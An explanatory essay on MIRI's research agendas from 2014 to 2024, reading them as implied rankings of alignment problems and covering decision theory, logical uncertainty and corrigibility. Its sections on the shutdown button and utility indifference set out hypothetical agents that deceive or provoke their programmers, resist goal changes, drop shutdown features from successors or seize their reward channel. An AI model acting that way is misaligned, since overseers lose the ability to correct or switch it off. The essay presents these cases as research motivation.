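# MIRI's research agendas, 2014 to 2024, read as rankings of alignment problems

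## MIRI, its research documents, and how to read a ranking from them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. For most of its history MIRI has worked on the alignment problem, which is how to build a smarter-than-human AI system that reliably acts in people's interests, and how to have good grounds for believing that it will.

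An agent, in this field, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals. Researchers often write an agent's goals as a utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. For each available action, an idealised agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces this way of describing choice from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 treated value as an internal quantity rather than money, to the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Early AI researchers similarly considered a machine intelligent to the extent that they could expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

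In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein, both then researchers at MIRI, use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an agent "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". One of their examples is an agent whose only goal is to increase the amount of diamond in its environment. Such an agent would bear people no ill will, but it would have a reason to take the resources they use, because more resources make almost any goal easier to reach. It would also have a reason to deceive its operators and resist a change to its goal, since an agent with some other goal would make less diamond. Soares and Fallenstein reserve the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals.

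### The periods and the documents

MIRI divides its history by its main work in each period. It began with the aim of bringing about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned about risks from AI. From 2013 it worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason, decide and trust other agents. An engineering-heavy programme replaced this as the main work from 2017 to 2020. Policy and communications have come first since 2024, and alignment research is now "a fairly small part" of the institute's activities, according to MIRI's *Research* page.

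A handful of documents mark these turns:

- 2014: the technical agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, which sorts problems under three challenges. MIRI later retitled it "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", to tell it apart from a parallel agenda, as a note of July 2016 in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* explains.
- 2016: the parallel agenda, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, with eight research areas.
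- 2018: *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, which regroups the agent-foundations problems. A MIRI reading guide, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence*, recommends it as the introduction to that research.
- November 2018: *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, on the engineering-heavy programme and the decision to keep most results internal.
- December 2020: MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), on the failure of that programme.
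- 2024: the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) sums it up: broad public communication and policy change are the "new top priority".

Between 2015 and 2018 MIRI also published yearly forecasts and ratings of its own progress.

### Why a choice of work is not a ranking of importance

A reader can try to infer a ranking of problems from the choices in these documents, since none of them lists problems in order of importance. The inference is easy to get wrong because MIRI can't fund work on everything its staff think matters, and importance is only one of the factors that decide where the money goes. In 2020 it expected to spend a little over $7.4 million.

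Another is tractability, which is how much progress a given amount of work can bring now. Soares and Fallenstein restrict their agenda to research that is "tractable today". Under such a rule, a problem that everything depends on may get little space if nobody knows how to start on it.

MIRI also chose its work partly by what other groups were already doing. In October 2013 its leaders met several critics and advisers, including Dario Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained why he had switched his focus from strategy research to technical research at the start of that year. He said MIRI had to begin making technical progress because no one else would. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the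 Center for Applied Rationality had meanwhile taken up strategy research, community-building and rationality training. Muehlhauser still thought strategy was important. He hoped that the able people drawn to technical problems would think about strategy too, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design safe systems.

He also said that his reasons differed from Yudkowsky's and were spread over more considerations, including that technical work got more traction with academics. Two of MIRI's leaders therefore backed the same choice for different reasons, so "MIRI's ranking" is a simplification.

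The choice of problems also depends on the skills of the staff. A group of logicians will choose different problems from a group of programmers even if both agree on what is important. When MIRI wound down its 2017 programme, some researchers left because the institute was moving away from lines of work that particularly suited them.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in its 2020 update that the field works "under a deadline", so it is better to drop a line of work that is going too slowly for one with a real chance of shaping the first systems of human-level generality. Some results may also be dangerous to publish because they could help others build such systems sooner. From 2018 MIRI kept its research internal by default, and in 2020 it warned that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole. A count of its papers from those years therefore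 reflects what MIRI was willing to release.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors who choose between charitable causes face the same problem, and the usual vocabulary for it comes from them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed it around 2013 for a project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. (Open Philanthropy had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022.) He applied it to political causes in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014). Importance was the humanitarian benefit that a small, medium or large victory would bring. Tractability was the prospect of winning one. Crowdedness was how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals, and whether it left gaps. Later writers mostly use the opposite term, neglectedness.

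Karnofsky did not think that one could assess importance, tractability and crowding separately. Judging how much a victory would be worth requires some idea of which victories are possible, and that is already a judgement about tractability. Tractability in turn depends on crowding, since a newcomer has more hope of changing things where existing efforts leave gaps. He claimed only to be able to tell enormously important areas from reasonably important or relatively unimportant ones, and he had limited confidence even in those grades.

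A sharper version followed in late 2014 from Owen Cotton-Barratt, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted it. EA Forum gives the definitions as ratios:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. The last ratio depends on how many resources the problem already has. Adding one researcher to a team of two increases it by 50%, while adding one to a team of two hundred increases it by 0.5%. The extra person therefore counts for a hundred times as much on the smaller team, provided each percentage increase in resources solves the same share of the problem. That condition holds when returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling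 of effort brings the same gain, so EA Forum's *ITN framework* limits the method to problems with diminishing, especially logarithmic, returns.

An organisation need not always give the three factors equal weight. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving reports that over a decade it came to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, because tractability is hard to judge over the medium term and can change within a few years. If an organisation insists on tractability, its choices can differ greatly from a ranking by importance alone. The less weight it gives tractability, the closer its choices come to that ranking.

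MIRI knew of these discussions early. Muehlhauser's interview for MIRI, *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses* (2013), is one of the sources that the EA Forum cites for the framework's origins. The 2014 agenda also has a heading that reads "Topics that are Tractable, Uncrowded, and Focused". The shared vocabulary does not show that MIRI used the formula, and Soares and Fallenstein attach no numbers to their criteria.

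### An invented example

In this invented example, problem A has an importance of 10, and a researcher-year spent on it has a 5% chance of producing progress. Problem B has an importance of 4 and a 25% chance. These chances combine tractability and neglectedness, and for simplicity, any progress is worth the problem's full importance. The expected value of a researcher-year is therefore 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 on A and 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 on B. An institute that wants the most good from its next researcher would assign that person to B, even though A is two and a half times as important.

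Now suppose other groups take up B until three times as many people work on it as before. If returns are logarithmic, an extra researcher-year on B brings a third of the chance it used to, about 8.3%, and is worth 0.33. The institute should then move to A, even though nobody has changed their mind about how important either problem is. The two options are equally good when the number of people on B has doubled, which brings its value down to 0.5.

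A shorter deadline can have the same effect. Suppose results on B take twelve years to become usable and results on A take four. B stays ahead while the institute is sure it has twelve years. If it comes to believe it has only a 40% chance of having twelve years and a 90% chance of having four, B's value falls to 0.4 and A's to 0.45, putting A ahead.

| Situation | Value of a year on A | Value of a year on B | Effort goes to |
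|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5 | 1.0 | B |
| Three times as many people on B | 0.5 | 0.33 | A |
| Less time left | 0.45 | 0.4 | A |

If the delays had been reversed, a shorter deadline would have widened B's lead. If neither problem could yield usable results in time, it might make sense to leave both and try to gain time, however important they were.

Someone who sees just the institute's first choice, B, can still learn a little about importance, but only if they know the chances. B's chance is five times A's, so the institute judges A to be less than five times as important as B. It may still consider A more important than B, or less important.

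### Which evidence counts for most

The best evidence for an implied ranking separates a problem's importance from the other factors that shape research choices. Explicit statements of priority do this best, followed by staff time, forecasts of progress, closures, and the space a problem gets in a document.

Only a statement can show which factor its author has in mind. Soares and Fallenstein call solving the problem of getting an agent to learn the right values "vital", which is a judgement of importance. They also write that the challenge of making an agent reliably pursue its given goals yields the largest number of currently tractable questions, which is a judgement of tractability. A count of researchers could not separate these two judgements. Statements still need careful reading, because MIRI writes partly for donors and recruits, and because "priority" can mean either importance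 or what to do first. When MIRI made policy its top priority, it cited growing pessimism about solving alignment in time. It was deciding what to do first, which does not imply that alignment had become less important.

Staff time has one advantage over words as evidence of priorities. An institute can call any problem vital without giving anything up, but a year that a researcher spends on one problem is lost to the others. However, staff time reflects every factor at once. Funders who want the most from their money try to equalise the return on the last dollar in each area, an approach that Oehlsen (2024) describes at Open Philanthropy, and an institute can do the same with people. If returns on the invented problems are logarithmic, and the starting figures hold when equal numbers of researchers work on each, the best division of nine researchers across the whole field is six on B and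 three on A. If outsiders already supply the six, an institute of three should put everyone on A. A reader could then wrongly infer from its staff list that B does not matter, or from the field's headcount that B matters twice as much as A. After 2018, outsiders also could not see most of what MIRI's researchers were doing.

Forecasts of progress bear only on tractability, but they supply the number missing from the inference above. Staff time and a forecast together put a limit on how much more important the neglected problem can be, and neither does so alone. Whether the forecast was accurate matters little here. MIRI acknowledged in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it had made less concrete progress than expected on the 2017 programme, but the mistaken expectation is still the relevant one for understanding why MIRI chose that programme.

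A closure is weaker evidence because it can have many causes. Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", and that he did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory. All three concern whether the work could succeed, not whether the problem mattered. The 2016 agenda may have ended because of staff departures. Issawiki's *Agent foundations* reports that MIRI cancelled it when two of its authors, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, left, but this is a page on a personal wiki and so a weak source. A closure is evidence about a problem's importance only if MIRI also states that the problem has stopped mattering, and then the evidence comes from the statement.

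The amount of space a document gives a problem is the weakest evidence of how it ranks that problem. Pages are easy to add, and a problem with many well-formed questions needs more of them than one that nobody yet knows how to state. In the 2014 agenda, reliable agent design takes up about six pages, while error tolerance and value learning get roughly one each. A reader who ranked the three challenges by length would put value learning, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as vital, at or near the bottom.

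## The 2014 agenda and its four selection criteria

MIRI released the agenda on 23 December 2014. In it, Soares and Fallenstein set out three challenges that people must meet if smarter-than-human AI is to be good for the world:

- Highly reliable agent design: how to make an agent that dependably pursues the goals its designers give it, even in situations they never imagined.
- Error tolerance: how to make an agent that cooperates with its programmers while they correct it, since early versions will contain mistakes.
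- Value learning: how to specify beneficial goals, chiefly by having the agent learn them.

The 2014 agenda divides reliable agent design into four topics (realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection) and treats each of the other two challenges as a single topic, for a total of six. Each topic has a supporting paper.

The agenda concentrated on basic concepts and theory because nobody knew much about how superintelligent systems would work, according to MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a page that collects the agenda and its papers. Soares and Fallenstein also doubted that testing alone could ever justify confidence in such a system. Their example is a search program that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used in 2002 to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks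 on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution.

Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal understanding of what problem a system is supposed to solve, and of why a particular system should solve it. Work on the first could start at once, but the second had to wait until there were systems to study. Their model was Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence, though critics disputed the premise. They expected it to help whether smarter-than-human systems were ten years away or a hundred.

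### Four tests for a research topic

The agenda mostly covers topics that pass four tests:

- Tractable: the topic contains concrete open problems on which researchers can make progress immediately.
- Uncrowded: few people work on it, and ordinary AI research may not solve it along the way.
- Focused: the results help people design aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general.
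- Impossible to delegate safely: people have to understand the topic before they can hand it to AI systems.

The focus test comes from a worry that people might learn enough to build very capable systems before they know how to make them reliable, which may give teams incentives to cut corners. The delegation test rests on an old idea in AI research, that a sufficiently capable machine could take over the work of improving machines. If early systems will do much of the research, people should spend their own time on what they need to know before they can trust those systems.

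Program verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification, fails the second criterion. Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs but leave it out, mainly because an active community already studies it. It is the agenda's clearest example of a topic they considered important and still excluded, so a topic's absence from the list does not mean they thought it unimportant.

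Computer vision fails the delegation test because an agent with almost any goal can pursue that goal better if it sees better, so the agent has its own reasons to improve its vision. Computer vision would presumably also fail the tests for crowding and focus, but Soares and Fallenstein use it only to illustrate delegation.

Corrigibility, the property of an agent that does not resist or manipulate attempts to correct it, meets this criterion because an agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers is a poor choice for research into removing that incentive. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the revised version of the agenda, makes the stronger claim that nobody can safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent that has incentives to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Every plan to have machines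 do the remaining work therefore depends on some success with error tolerance. This judgement about which problems other work depends on is closer to a statement of importance than a count of open questions is.

Decision theory is a harder case, because someone might build a system that makes good enough decisions in a narrow domain and ask it to work out a better theory. Soares and Fallenstein reply that people need a solid grasp of a task before they delegate it, or they may ask the wrong question. A programmer who understands Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, can ask a machine for better approximations to it. It would be much harder to delegate "find good ways to update probabilities" without knowing any probability theory.

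The tests for tractability and crowding match two of the three factors that donors use. The tests for focus and delegation are closer to the third, importance, because they concern whether alignment in particular needs the work and whether people must do it first. But none of the four measures how much harm would follow if a problem stayed unsolved. All four are also pass-or-fail, so they select topics for the list without ranking them.

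### Realistic world-models

An agent needs a model of the world to predict what its actions will do. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an idealised way of learning one. A predictor receives a bit, a 0 or a 1, at each step and has to guess the next. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and increases the weight of those that fit the bits so far.

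Solomonoff's predictor sits outside the world it predicts and is connected to it only by a stream of bits, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world. Soares and Fallenstein call the problem of learning from inside the world "naturalized induction". To state it formally, researchers would have to specify which possible environments contain the agent's own algorithm, what simplicity means across that set, and how to score the agent's performance.

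The other problem under this heading concerns goals. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's set-up to an agent that acts to maximise a reward it receives through its inputs. An agent that did this extremely well would probably seize control of its input channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Designers would do better to score what happens in the world, but then the agent has to find the goal's objects in its own model. Suppose they ask for diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. The agent's model may be a long program in which nothing is labelled "atom", and the agent may later replace it with a model based on quantum physics. Working out what counts as diamond in each model is called ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a goal or a model refers to.

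### Decision theory and the exact copy

The standard way to choose an action is to work out what would happen under each available one and take the best. This is difficult to apply to a deterministic program, which will return exactly one action and never take the others. A theory of counterfactuals would specify how to construct the imaginary world in which the program acts differently. Soares and Fallenstein name this as one problem and add a narrower one, logical counterfactuals, about what such a change would imply for other programs.

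The prisoner's dilemma shows why this is difficult. Two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs to one player, in a common version, are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Now let the other player be an exact copy of the agent, running the same deterministic program on the same information. Both know this. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, treats the copy's choice as a fixed fact, because nothing the agent does can physically affect it. The agent gives some probability p to the copy cooperating and compares its options:

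- cooperate: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- defect: 5 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

The expected payoff for defecting is higher than for cooperating by p + 1, which is between 1 and 2 for every value of p. The agent therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting.

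The calculation wrongly holds p constant while the agent's choice varies. Two copies of a deterministic program given the same input must return the same output, even though neither copy affects the other. The payoffs of 5 and 0 both require the copies to choose differently, which is impossible. That leaves 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperation is better.

Many decision theorists reject this conclusion. They hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational because the agent gains by defecting whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein agree that someone who could alter the agent's program after the copying, but before the game, should make it defect. But they are interested in which decision procedure to write in the first place for an agent that will meet its copy.

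The problem also arises without exact copies, which are rare. Suppose the other player matches the agent's choice with probability q. Cooperating then yields 3q on average, and defecting yields q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better whenever q is above 5/7, about 71%. At 90%, cooperating averages 2.7 and defecting averages 1.4. Soares and Fallenstein think an AI system could face such cases with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and might predict its choices about that accurately.

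The 90% calculation uses the agent's own choice as evidence about the other player's. Philosophers have adopted this as a general rule, called evidential decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein reject it because of cases like this one. An AI system that trades shares estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system would refuse.

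An evidential reasoner that receives the message will pay, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal and that it will lose $100 million instead of $150 million. But the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. A system that pays receives the message in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, so its average loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or $100.2 million. A system that refuses loses an average of 0.004 × 150, or $0.6 million.

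Causal decision theory gets this second case right and the exact copy wrong, while evidential decision theory does the reverse. A satisfactory theory would have to take into account links that arise because two things run the same computation, and ignore mere correlations. Nobody had a formal account of the difference. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a program still counts as a copy if it is written in a different programming language, or if it does the same thing only 98% of the time. They were still optimistic, partly because of a 2014 result by Mihály Bárász and colleagues. In their model, programs that could read each other's code cooperated in the one-shot dilemma without becoming exploitable.

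### Logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection

Ordinary probability theory deals with missing facts, and assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from the facts it has. Soares and Fallenstein show what this leaves out with the example of a ball that drops into a complex machine and comes out of one of two chutes. A person may know the position of every lever and still be unable to say which chute, because working it out takes too long. This kind of ignorance is called logical uncertainty, and almost all practical reasoning involves some of it.

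A reasoner that assigns probabilities to unproved statements has to consider possibilities that are in fact contradictory. The problem of impossible possibilities is how a reasoner with limited time should handle them. Soares and Fallenstein suggest starting from any assignment of true and false that looks consistent so far, and dropping it once a contradiction appears. The problem of logical priors is what probabilities the reasoner should assign before it has proved anything. Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive answer in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no computer program can even approximate it.

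Vingean reflection is reasoning reliably about an agent smarter than oneself. It matters if people build a system that then improves itself or builds a successor, because the outcome depends on how well the first system judged the second. The first system can't work out what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein compare checking a military drone with checking an AI general. Engineers might prove that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general has to run a whole war and will think of strategies that nobody foresaw.

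An agent might demand proof before making decisions this risky. It might try to argue that its successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. This argument fails because, as Kurt Gödel proved, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which gives the Löbian obstacle its name, is a stronger result: if such a system proves "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then it also proves P. An agent that accepted that conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1.

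The agent could avoid the contradiction by trusting only successors that use a weaker logic, but then every generation would have to use a weaker logic than the last. The problem named in the agenda is how agents can become very confident in others that reason as they do without running into such paradoxes. Realistic agents would rely mostly on probabilities instead of proofs, but Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same obstacles carry over to early attempts at probabilistic logic.

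### Error tolerance and the shutdown button

The agenda names three problems under error tolerance, of which corrigibility is the broadest. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At the least, it must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures or report the damage. Any new agents it builds must also be corrigible.

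Leaving an agent uncertain about its goal and letting it learn from people does not ensure that it will accept being turned off. If it is told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, it may start drugging them, and learning whether opiates or stimulants work better will not make it accept shutdown. Penalties for deception also fall short, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has reason to search for a method that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, and they want a design in which the incentive to deceive never arises.

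They study the shutdown button as a miniature of the whole problem and do not expect anyone to fit such buttons to real agents. An agent has a utility function N for normal operation, which may contain errors, and another, S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent:

1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent the press;
3. has no incentive to cause it;
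4. builds only successors that also obey the button;
5. otherwise maximises N.

The obvious combination uses N while the button is untouched and S after a press, but it can give the agent a reason to prevent or cause a press. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. If shutdown is worth 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average. If deceiving the programmers cuts the chance of a press to 10% but lowers the value of normal operation to 9, it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives them. If shutdown is instead worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15. If provoking the programmers raises the chance of a press to 90% and also lowers the value of normal operation to 9, it is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent provokes them. The agent leaves the button alone only when shutdown is worth about as much as normal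 operation.

Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, keeps the two values equal as circumstances change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the combined function U is:

- no press: U = N
- press: U = S + f, where f = (expected N if there is no press) − (expected S if there is a press)

The expectations in f depend on what the agent has done before the press. The first term compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down, and the second removes what it would gain. The expected value of U is therefore the same with or without a press, so the agent will not give up anything to change the chance of one. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, because f is already fixed and only S can affect its last choice.

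The formula fails the fourth requirement completely. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and leaving out the shutdown feature gains 1 under N but loses 100 under S. If the switch is pressed, S is 100 lower, but f is 101 higher because its first term has risen by 1 and the term it subtracts has fallen by 100. The agent gains 1 whether or not the switch is pressed, so it omits the feature. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, lists as one aim of this research an agent that wants to preserve its switch when it modifies itself, but the formula gives the agent no such motive.

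It also creates a new incentive to press the button. Suppose the agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. Before the toss, the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of N without a press is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, acting as if the button could never be pressed and as if arranging a press after tails guaranteed heads.

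Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors but still makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles. Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of counterfactuals might remove the incentive to build the arm, which would make part of corrigibility depend on decision theory. They conclude that the shutdown problem is still wide open.

Utility indifference, which the agenda lists as a separate problem, is the question of whether any utility function lets an agent switch preferences on demand without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the switch. The remaining problem, domesticity, is how to give an agent a safe incentive to have little impact on the world. "Little impact" is hard even to define, because an agent physically changes the world whenever it updates its memory, and its behaviour influences its programmers, who then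 influence everything else.

### Value learning

A reliable and correctable agent can still do great damage if it has the wrong goal. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system that sets out to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Its designers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but that phrase relies on much shared human knowledge. Even a system that understood what they meant might not act on it, just as people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but still use contraceptives.

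Writing out human intentions in full is as impractical as writing a rule by hand that recognises every picture of a cat, so the agent would have to learn them from examples. This raises three technical problems. The first, multi-level world-models, is how an agent can build a model from raw sense data in which it can locate the things people care about. The second, ambiguity identification, is how an agent can notice gaps in its examples. If every scene marked "good" shows happy people, an agent might conclude that people value smiling puppets. It would need to notice that its examples do not distinguish the two, and ask. The third, operator modelling, is how to extract preferences from a model of the person giving instructions, and keep doing so as the model becomes more accurate.

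Soares and Fallenstein label the last problem, normative uncertainty, philosophical. It is the question of what one ought to do when unsure what one ought to do. They largely set it aside because the work still belongs mostly to philosophy, so even within value learning, a question's readiness affects how much attention it gets.

### What the count of problems shows

Both versions of the agenda name the same fifteen problems:

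| Challenge | Named problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent design | Naturalized induction, ontology identification, theory of counterfactuals, logical counterfactuals, impossible possibilities, logical priors, Vingean reflection, Löbian obstacle | 8 |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility, utility indifference, domesticity | 3 |
| Value learning | Multi-level world-models, ambiguity identification, operator modelling, normative uncertainty (philosophical) | 3 + 1 |

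More than half of the agenda's problems concern reliability. The authors say that reliability yields the most currently tractable questions, and they chose problems partly for tractability, which is enough to explain the count.

The count also depends on how finely the agenda divides each topic. The Löbian obstacle is Vingean reflection in formal logic, logical counterfactuals are part of a general theory of counterfactuals, and utility indifference is one approach to corrigibility. Merging each of these pairs leaves six problems on reliability, two on error tolerance and four on value learning. Ontology identification, which is about locating a goal's objects in a model of the world, could reasonably be classed under value learning. Reliability and value learning would then have five problems each, without any change to the proposed research.

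Error tolerance may have few named problems partly because the topic was young. MIRI published its corrigibility paper on 18 October 2014 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014), two months before the agenda, and at the time called corrigibility "a new problem area". Soares and colleagues still write that failing to produce corrigible agents seems reason enough to abandon a project or method. They say nothing as strong about any of the eight reliability problems in the agenda.

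The 2014 agenda calls value learning "vital", but it describes other topics in similarly strong terms: it says it is "vitally important" that an agent's reasoning under logical uncertainty be trustworthy, and it calls reasoning about smarter successors "critically important" and a better understanding of corrigible reasoning "essential". The word "vital" therefore doesn't show that value learning ranked first, though it does show that the topic's small share of the list didn't reflect low regard.

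A better argument for putting reliability first is that good values are of little use in an agent that cannot pursue them dependably. Soares and Fallenstein describe work on reliability as the search for an architecture that is "alignable in the first place". But they also write that reliable and error-tolerant designs are beneficial only if the agent has the right goals. If people must meet all three challenges, failing at any one forfeits the benefit of the other two. The challenges would then be equally important, but differ in how much anyone could do about them in 2014.

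The eight problems on reliability therefore show where Soares and Fallenstein saw openings for the next researcher. Soares made a different selection for another audience in March 2015. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares 2015), a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, gave corrigibility and value learning as two examples of problems that MIRI would study. A reader who knew only that post might think reliability came last. The post also leaves out the criterion of focus and keeps the other three. Its introduction credits Muehlhauser instead of Soares.

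### The revised version

The revision moves the four tests from the discussion at the end to a section near the beginning called "Why These Problems?". In the first version, the six topics came before the explanation of how the authors had chosen them, and delegation had its own section. The revised introduction lists all four tests in one sentence. The authors also make their assumption about time plainer by asking why anyone should start now if smarter-than-human AI is likely to be decades away. Starting with idealised theory is easier to justify if there are decades in which to apply it.

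The heading "The Value Learning Problem" becomes "Value Specification". This matches the introduction, which describes the challenge as how to specify beneficial goals formally, with learning as the way to do so. The problems under the heading are the same, and Soares and Fallenstein still call a solution vital.

The larger change is in MIRI's answer to readers who wondered why decision theory and logical uncertainty took up so much of the agenda. In the first version, MIRI asks whether alignment research should instead focus mainly on constraining AI systems or on value learning, and replies that progress on the theory would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design. In the revised version, MIRI checks the topics against its own selection criteria. It says they are certainly not crowded and expects progress in the near future, though it is less sure that anyone can solve the problems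 completely.

The agenda concedes more on focus. It says that a "more intuitive" set of alignment problems might give greater weight to constraint or value learning, and that work on its own topics might make intelligent systems in general easier to build. The first version also admitted the second point. The agenda still maintains that the work helps alignment more than capability, but its wording has weakened from "drastically easier" to "markedly easier". Of the four criteria, focus is therefore the one that the decision-theory and logical-uncertainty topics meet least comfortably. Their place on the list depends on the claim that people must understand ideal reasoning before they can judge practical systems.

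## The dispute over studying idealised reasoning first

MIRI's argument for working out the theory of ideal reasoning before anyone builds very capable systems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have good reason to trust a practical shortcut only if they know which ideal solution it approximates.
2. Ordinary AI research may not supply that ideal, because people can build very capable systems without it.
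3. Once a system is smarter than people, they may be unable to undo a mistake in its design.
4. The theory therefore has to come first.

The argument also assumes that such an ideal exists and that researchers can find it in time to influence what others build. Critics have mostly disputed this assumption or the first premise.

### Chess, diamonds and cannonballs

Soares and Fallenstein defend the first premise with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax, because each step in a machine's calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from a position. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine could not play chess. He lacked Shannon's idea of searching a tree of possible moves, and without it nobody could have explained why a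 shortcut for choosing moves should work. The theory was not enough on its own, since Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came forty-six years after Shannon's paper.

On the second premise, they point out that theory has come before application in some fields and after it in others. Causal decision theory, which defects against an exact copy of itself, might still be good enough for building a smarter-than-human system. Its builders would then have no pressing reason to look for a better theory.

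*MIRI's Approach* (2015), a blog post, gave a fuller version. MIRI chose problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had a computer the size of Jupiter and a very simple goal. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. With enough computing power, a program could use Solomonoff's method to model the box and give the answers it predicts will score highest. People therefore know how to solve computer vision in principle, though not in practice.

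The same method fails if the goal is to fill the world with diamond, because no box supplies a score and the program would have to look for diamond inside its own models. Nobody knew how to solve this problem, called ontology identification, with a computer of any size. MIRI worked on problems like this one, which people couldn't yet solve even in principle. It said that problems people could solve in principle but not in practice were important for capability but "lower-priority" for alignment. This is one of the few places where MIRI ranks whole classes of problem. MIRI also claimed that this way of choosing problems finds useful ones whatever future systems look like, but admitted that the claim was controversial.

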